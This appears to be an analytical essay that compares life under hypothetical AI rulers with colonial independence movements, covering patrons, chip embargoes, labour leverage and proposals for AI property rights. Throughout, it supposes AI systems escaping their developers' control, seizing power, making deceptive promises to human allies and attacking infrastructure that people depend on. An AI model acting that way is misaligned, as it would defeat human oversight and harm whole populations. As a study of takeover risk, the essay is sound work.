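Some AI systems might remain loyal to humans after others had taken control, or might be weak enough to want human allies. Published models make this more likely, because people around the world can keep their own copies. Nobody can recall Kimi K3, for example. But a copy is useless without chips and electricity, and whoever was in control could find a large data centre far more easily than a hidden rifle. A coalition of humans and friendly AI systems would do much better if a state sheltered its computers, as Tunisia sheltered Algeria's FLN.

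Humans would also have to decide which AI systems to trust. A system trying to free them and a system trying to replace their ruler would both offer help and probably make the same promises. Barzani had a similar problem with the Shah, but he knew what the Shah wanted from Iraq. Humans could test a system's behaviour and inspect its computations, though a movement in hiding would have little time or equipment for either.

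The coalition's best opportunity might be to build something more capable than the ruler. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a loyal AI system may be unable to supervise a much more capable one because it may not understand what that system is doing. A dominant institution might therefore have to stay at the forefront of AI or forbid anyone else to go beyond it. Superintelligent rulers could probably manage this. But if the rulers had roughly human ability, others could build much more capable systems, so the rulers would have to police AI research everywhere with the limited forces they had in their early years.

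Humans who managed to build such a system would depend on it to defeat the ruler and to leave them free afterwards. They would have had less time to check its goals than the original developers, whose systems had escaped control.

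## What humans could offer a patron, and on what terms

If an outside power survived an AI takeover, it would still need a reason to help people living under the new rulers. That power could be either a state that had kept control of its own AI or a rival AI system. Patrons in the historical cases usually wanted their clients to fight or occupy an enemy, and seldom wanted their labour. France armed the American rebels because they were fighting Britain, and the CIA valued the Iraqi Kurds because they kept Baghdad's army busy.

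A patron could therefore still have reason to support humans who had become useless as workers, provided that they could make trouble for the AI systems in charge. Bargaining directly with those systems would be harder, because rulers make concessions to their own subjects mainly when they need those subjects' work, and AI could remove that need.

### The colonial routes and their nearest AI counterparts

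| How colonies gained leverage | Nearest AI counterpart | What it needs | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler needed workers and soldiers (India in both world wars) | AI rulers need people to run power stations, mines and chip plants | Work that machines cannot yet do, and workers who can refuse it | Robots, forced labour or enough willing workers |
| War drained the ruler (Britain by 1945) | AI rulers use up chips, energy and machines in fighting a rival | A long war | A quick victory or a settlement |
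| An invader broke the ruler's control (Japan in South-East Asia) | An attack or technical failure disables the rulers' systems in one region | People there who are ready to take over | Backup copies and spare computers |
| A lender made the ruler withdraw (the United States at Suez) | A supplier withholds chips, spare parts or fuel | Something the rulers cannot get elsewhere in time | Stockpiles and self-sufficiency |
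| A patron equipped the movement (China in Vietnam) | A rival gives people computers, AI systems, weapons or a refuge | A rival that gains when the rulers are weaker | Surveillance, or a deal between the rival and the rulers |

A disruption of authority would probably be shorter under AI rulers. After Japan surrendered, the Dutch needed months to bring soldiers and officials back to Java, and the Indonesian republic used the time to set up a government. AI officials could go back to work as soon as they had computers, electricity and a network. A movement would have to destroy or seize the equipment to keep them out for long.

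Withholding supplies might work better. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If AI systems took over the United States but not these suppliers, the suppliers could put pressure on them by doing nothing, as George Humphrey did to Britain in 1956. The pressure would build more slowly than it did on Britain, which was running out of reserves within weeks, because chips work for years. If a tenth of the AI systems' remaining chips failed each year without being replaced, 59 per cent would still work after five years. The embargo would hurt sooner if a rival's stock was growing at the same time.

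An embargo would benefit the population living under the rulers only if the suppliers asked for something on its behalf. The population would have more to offer a rival that needed scouts and saboteurs. A technician who services a data centre's cooling system, for example, knows how to disable it and where the spare parts are. This usefulness comes from being near the machines, so it might outlast most jobs. The rulers could end it by keeping people away from anything important, but they would first need robots to do the work.

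### Labour, taxes and soldiers

Bargaining through work and military service looks like the weakest route, although it helped India a good deal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. A state that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content, and even a dictator needs police who will obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

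Their closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would go to the owners of AI systems, or to the systems themselves. The state could tax it and share it out, but citizens would then depend on the state for income, and the state would no longer need to tax their work.

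Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence without AI systems ever revolting. *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* similarly argues that AI that replaces labour weakens society's incentive to care about people and entrenches whoever already has power. This would be worse after a takeover, because people would also have lost their votes.

Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a democracy when it began producing oil in 1971, and its voters have kept control of the revenue. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work, so its case is evidence only that good institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its people.

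Colonial history suggests that being needed does not help people who cannot refuse. King Leopold's agents in the Congo needed Africans to collect rubber, and forced them to do it by taking hostages and burning villages. AI rulers with cheap surveillance might find it even easier to force people to work, or to stop them from organising a strike.

A strike would also do less harm to the rulers as computing became cheaper. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. At the 2022 price that Finnveden and colleagues give for computing equal to a human brain, that wage would be $10 an hour. After a decade of the price falls they report, it would be between $1.67 and about 3 cents. A shortage of chips could keep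 wages higher for a while, but *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law requires wages to stay above what people need to live.

### Trade with more capable machines

Trade might still protect people who are worse than AI at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She could earn $500 in that time, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI system with better uses for its computing time might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason.

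Whether an AI system would trade with people depends on what it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so a system short of chips could gain by hiring people and paying them in energy or medicines. But a system short of energy would compete with people for it. Salib and Goldstein think such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". People could also sell land and other resources, but only until they had sold them all.

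Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages before they become dangerous. In their model, humans and an AI system each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does. Enforceable contracts let the two sides make a series of small trades, each worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned just over 5,000 from them, more than it could have won by attacking.

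This calculation counts a distant trade as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more of them were necessary. But if each trade is worth only a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series has a limited total:

3 + 3d + 3d<sup>2</sup> + … = 3 / (1 − d)

The total reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994. The discount also has to account for the risk that trade will stop. If an AI system estimated a 0.1 per cent chance after each trade that humans would no longer be useful, it could expect only 3,000 from trading and would do better to attack.

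The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little. But trade evidently protects people only while the AI system expects to keep benefiting from it for a long time. Salib and Goldstein themselves worry that particular human advantages could expire "in a matter of years, instead of decades". They hope new technology, such as brain implants, will help people keep up.

They also acknowledge that peaceful trade is only one stable outcome of their game. Mutual attack is another, because neither side wants to be the only one that held back. Humans could show that they intend to cooperate by granting rights early.

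A takeover would undermine the arrangement. *Why Comparative Advantage Does Not Help Horses* notes that the standard theory of trade assumes that the partners own themselves. A dictator who conquered a country could give its people the work they did best without leaving them any better off. Salib and Goldstein's plan relies on human courts to enforce contracts with AI systems. After a takeover, AI rulers would control the courts, and humans would be the ones asking for rights.

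Rulers far more capable than people would have little reason to agree. Salib and Goldstein expect legal rights to make a difference only with moderately powerful systems, which could threaten humanity but would lose a lot by fighting it. Bales's argument about domination also applies best to AI systems of middling ability. Rulers in that range might at least prefer paid workers to ones they had to watch constantly.

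### Property without usefulness

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues in *The Case for AI Property Rights* that people could keep what they own even if nobody wanted their labour. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take all the property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't already own, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that property everywhere would then look unsafe, and people would stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob humans, especially if they expected newer systems to overtake them.

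In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), interviewer Daniel Filan objected that AI systems could agree to rob only those who no longer did anything useful. Assadi replied that systems useful today would expect to become obsolete too, so they would not want such a rule. This is a good reply if new models keep replacing old ones that care about their own savings. It is less convincing if a system can upgrade itself, or is content to be replaced by a successor with the same goals.

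Filan also worried that one seizure could lead to others. In his example, each AI system has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to take human property. If 100 such systems acted independently, the chance that at least one would start would be 39 per cent. The others might punish it, or they might conclude that property was no longer safe and join in.

Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain a single AI system that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy, or a group that coordinated extremely well. Assadi puts the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or slavery at around 5 to 10 per cent if AI has property rights, and perhaps twice that if it does not.

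Assadi also notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. But the British relied on the princes to govern much of India, so this is weak evidence of how rulers treat owners they don't need. The Cherokees of the south-eastern United States are a closer parallel. They had adopted American farming methods and an American-style government, and in 1832 the Supreme Court held that the laws of Georgia had no force in their territory. The American army expelled them six years later. Even if Assadi is right that the expulsion was irrational because it gave other Native nations less reason to trust American treaties, the United States still carried it out.

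People could also keep their property but lose their influence. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares them to European aristocrats, who owned most of the land and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost their dominance within one or two centuries, even in countries where the change was peaceful, because most of the new wealth came from factories and railways. Some readers objected that many of the aristocrats' heirs are still rich. Those heirs do live comfortably, but they no longer control politics.

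Many people would not have enough property to live on. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the Capital After AGI*, warn that those with little savings might be unable to support themselves if AI took their jobs, and they compare proposals for redistributing the gains. Any such scheme needs a government willing to carry it out. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* adds that a property right is often just an entry in a database run by a state or company and backed by the state's power. AI rulers could change that entry after a takeover.

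I would not expect property alone to restrain such rulers.

 It would be more likely to help if several AI systems shared power and each feared that the others would take its property next.

### What people might still hold

AI rulers could cancel a company's ownership of a power station in an afternoon, but they might need years to replace the people who keep it running. The estimates below are guesses that depend heavily on how many capable robots exist at the time of the takeover.

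Legal authority could disappear fastest. Soldiers, bank clerks and tax officials follow orders because a recognized government issues them, and AI systems already running the ministries' computers could issue or forge such orders within days. Authority might last longer abroad. When Germany conquered Norway in 1940, the Norwegian government escaped to London and kept control of about 1,000 merchant ships, which made it a valuable ally. A human government in exile might control money, satellites or data centres in countries that still recognized it.

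AI systems might also take control of an electricity grid within hours by breaking into its software. They would still need people to repair lines, deliver fuel and replace worn parts, probably for several years. A walkout by these workers could cause serious shortages, but hospitals and water pumps might fail before data centres with their own generators did.

Chip plants are harder to capture in working order. A new one usually takes several years to build, and it depends on specialized suppliers in many countries and on engineers whose experience nobody has fully written down. The engineers could therefore have leverage for years, unless the rulers already had enough chips. Salib and Goldstein suggest preparing a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing that production would hurt AI systems much more than people, who can manage with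 older chips. The dead-hand system would deter a takeover only if the AI systems knew about it and could not disable it first.

People might keep most of their land for decades, because machines would have no immediate use for it, but only until the rulers wanted it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials even without force. People would probably lose land near cheap power and water first.

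### The price of a patron

A patron could become the next ruler. In May 1898, during its war with Spain, the United States brought the exiled rebel leader Emilio Aguinaldo back to the Philippines on an American ship. Aguinaldo's forces took much of the country from Spain and declared independence in June. In December Spain sold the islands to the United States for $20 million. The Filipinos then fought their former patron, and as many as 200,000 civilians died, mostly from disease and hunger. The Philippines did not become independent until 1946.

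An AI patron that defeated the rulers would have a similar opportunity, and perhaps no voters at home to object. It could also abandon its clients for a better offer, as the Shah abandoned the Kurds. Salib and Goldstein's idea of many small trades suggests a partial defence. People could give the patron information about one data centre at a time, and expect computers or weapons after each. Neither side would then lose much if the other cheated. Hussein, by contrast, supplied an entire revolt before Britain had to keep its promise.

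Trading help for concessions in stages cannot protect people at the end of the war, when the patron no longer needs their help. By then they would need their own forces or another power to turn to. The American rebels had both in 1782.

The war might kill the people it was supposed to free. When American troops returned to Manila in February 1945, General MacArthur tried to protect civilians by forbidding air attacks on the city. His commanders also restricted artillery at first, but used it heavily once their losses rose. About 100,000 civilians died in a month. Japanese troops massacred many of them, and American shelling killed others. In a war between AI systems, both sides would have reason to attack the power stations that people also depend on. They might also use weapons that harm people but not machines, such as engineered diseases, and neither side would necessarily need the people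 who survived.

### Decades of waiting, or a few years

Even successful movements often waited a long time for a patron to commit openly. Americans began fighting Britain in April 1775 and allied with France 34 months later. Ho Chi Minh's republic waited more than four years for any foreign government to recognize it. Both movements survived in the meantime because the colonial powers could not police every village.

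AI rulers might not leave people that much time. They could copy software officials in minutes, but factories, robots and power stations would take longer to build, so replacing human workers would probably take years. If it took three years, a patron as slow as France would arrive just as its clients were losing most of what they had to offer. A patron that used AI to plan and produce weapons might act faster, but it would still have to decide the risk was worth taking.

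Colonized peoples could also lose a revolt and still win independence later. The Dutch crushed a Communist revolt in Indonesia in 1926 and 1927, and Indonesians won independence 22 years later. A failed revolt against AI rulers could make the next one harder by showing the rulers which workers to replace first and where to add surveillance.

Indonesian nationalists already had leaders and trained soldiers when their chance came in 1945. People who began to organise only after an AI takeover would have to do so under surveillance, during the few years when the rulers still needed them.
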